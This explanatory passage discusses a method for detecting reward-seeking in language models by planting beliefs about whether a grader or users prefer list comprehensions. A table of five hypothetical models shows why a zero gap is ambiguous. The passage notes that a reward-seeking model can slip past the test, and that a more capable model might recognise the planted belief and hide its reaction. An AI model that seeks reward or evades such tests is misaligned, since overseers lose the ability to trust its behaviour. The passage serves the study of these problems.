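A positive result is informative because few motives other than reward-seeking would produce it. The table shows what five imaginary models would do in the test with comprehensions and loops, and why a gap of zero is much harder to interpret.

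| Model | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pleases the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 |
| pleases users | 0% | 100% | −100 |
| wants the shortest program | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| would please the grader, but forgets the documents | 70% | 70% | 0 |

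The third model pursues its goal perfectly, the fourth has no goal, and the fifth is a reward-seeker that the test has missed. Højmark and colleagues warn about the fifth case because they had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked. If the method finds nothing in a new model, the model may not be a reward-seeker, or the method may need more adjustment. A more capable model might also recognize that the belief was planted and hide its reaction.

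Testing more motives helps only up to a point, because a model might follow an authority that nobody included, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, and show little preference between the grader and users. The researchers say they can't rule out that such an authority has more influence than the grader. The same difficulty arose in studies of goal misgeneralisation, which used much simpler agents. Ruling out the coin as the CoinRun agent's goal didn't show what it was pursuing instead.
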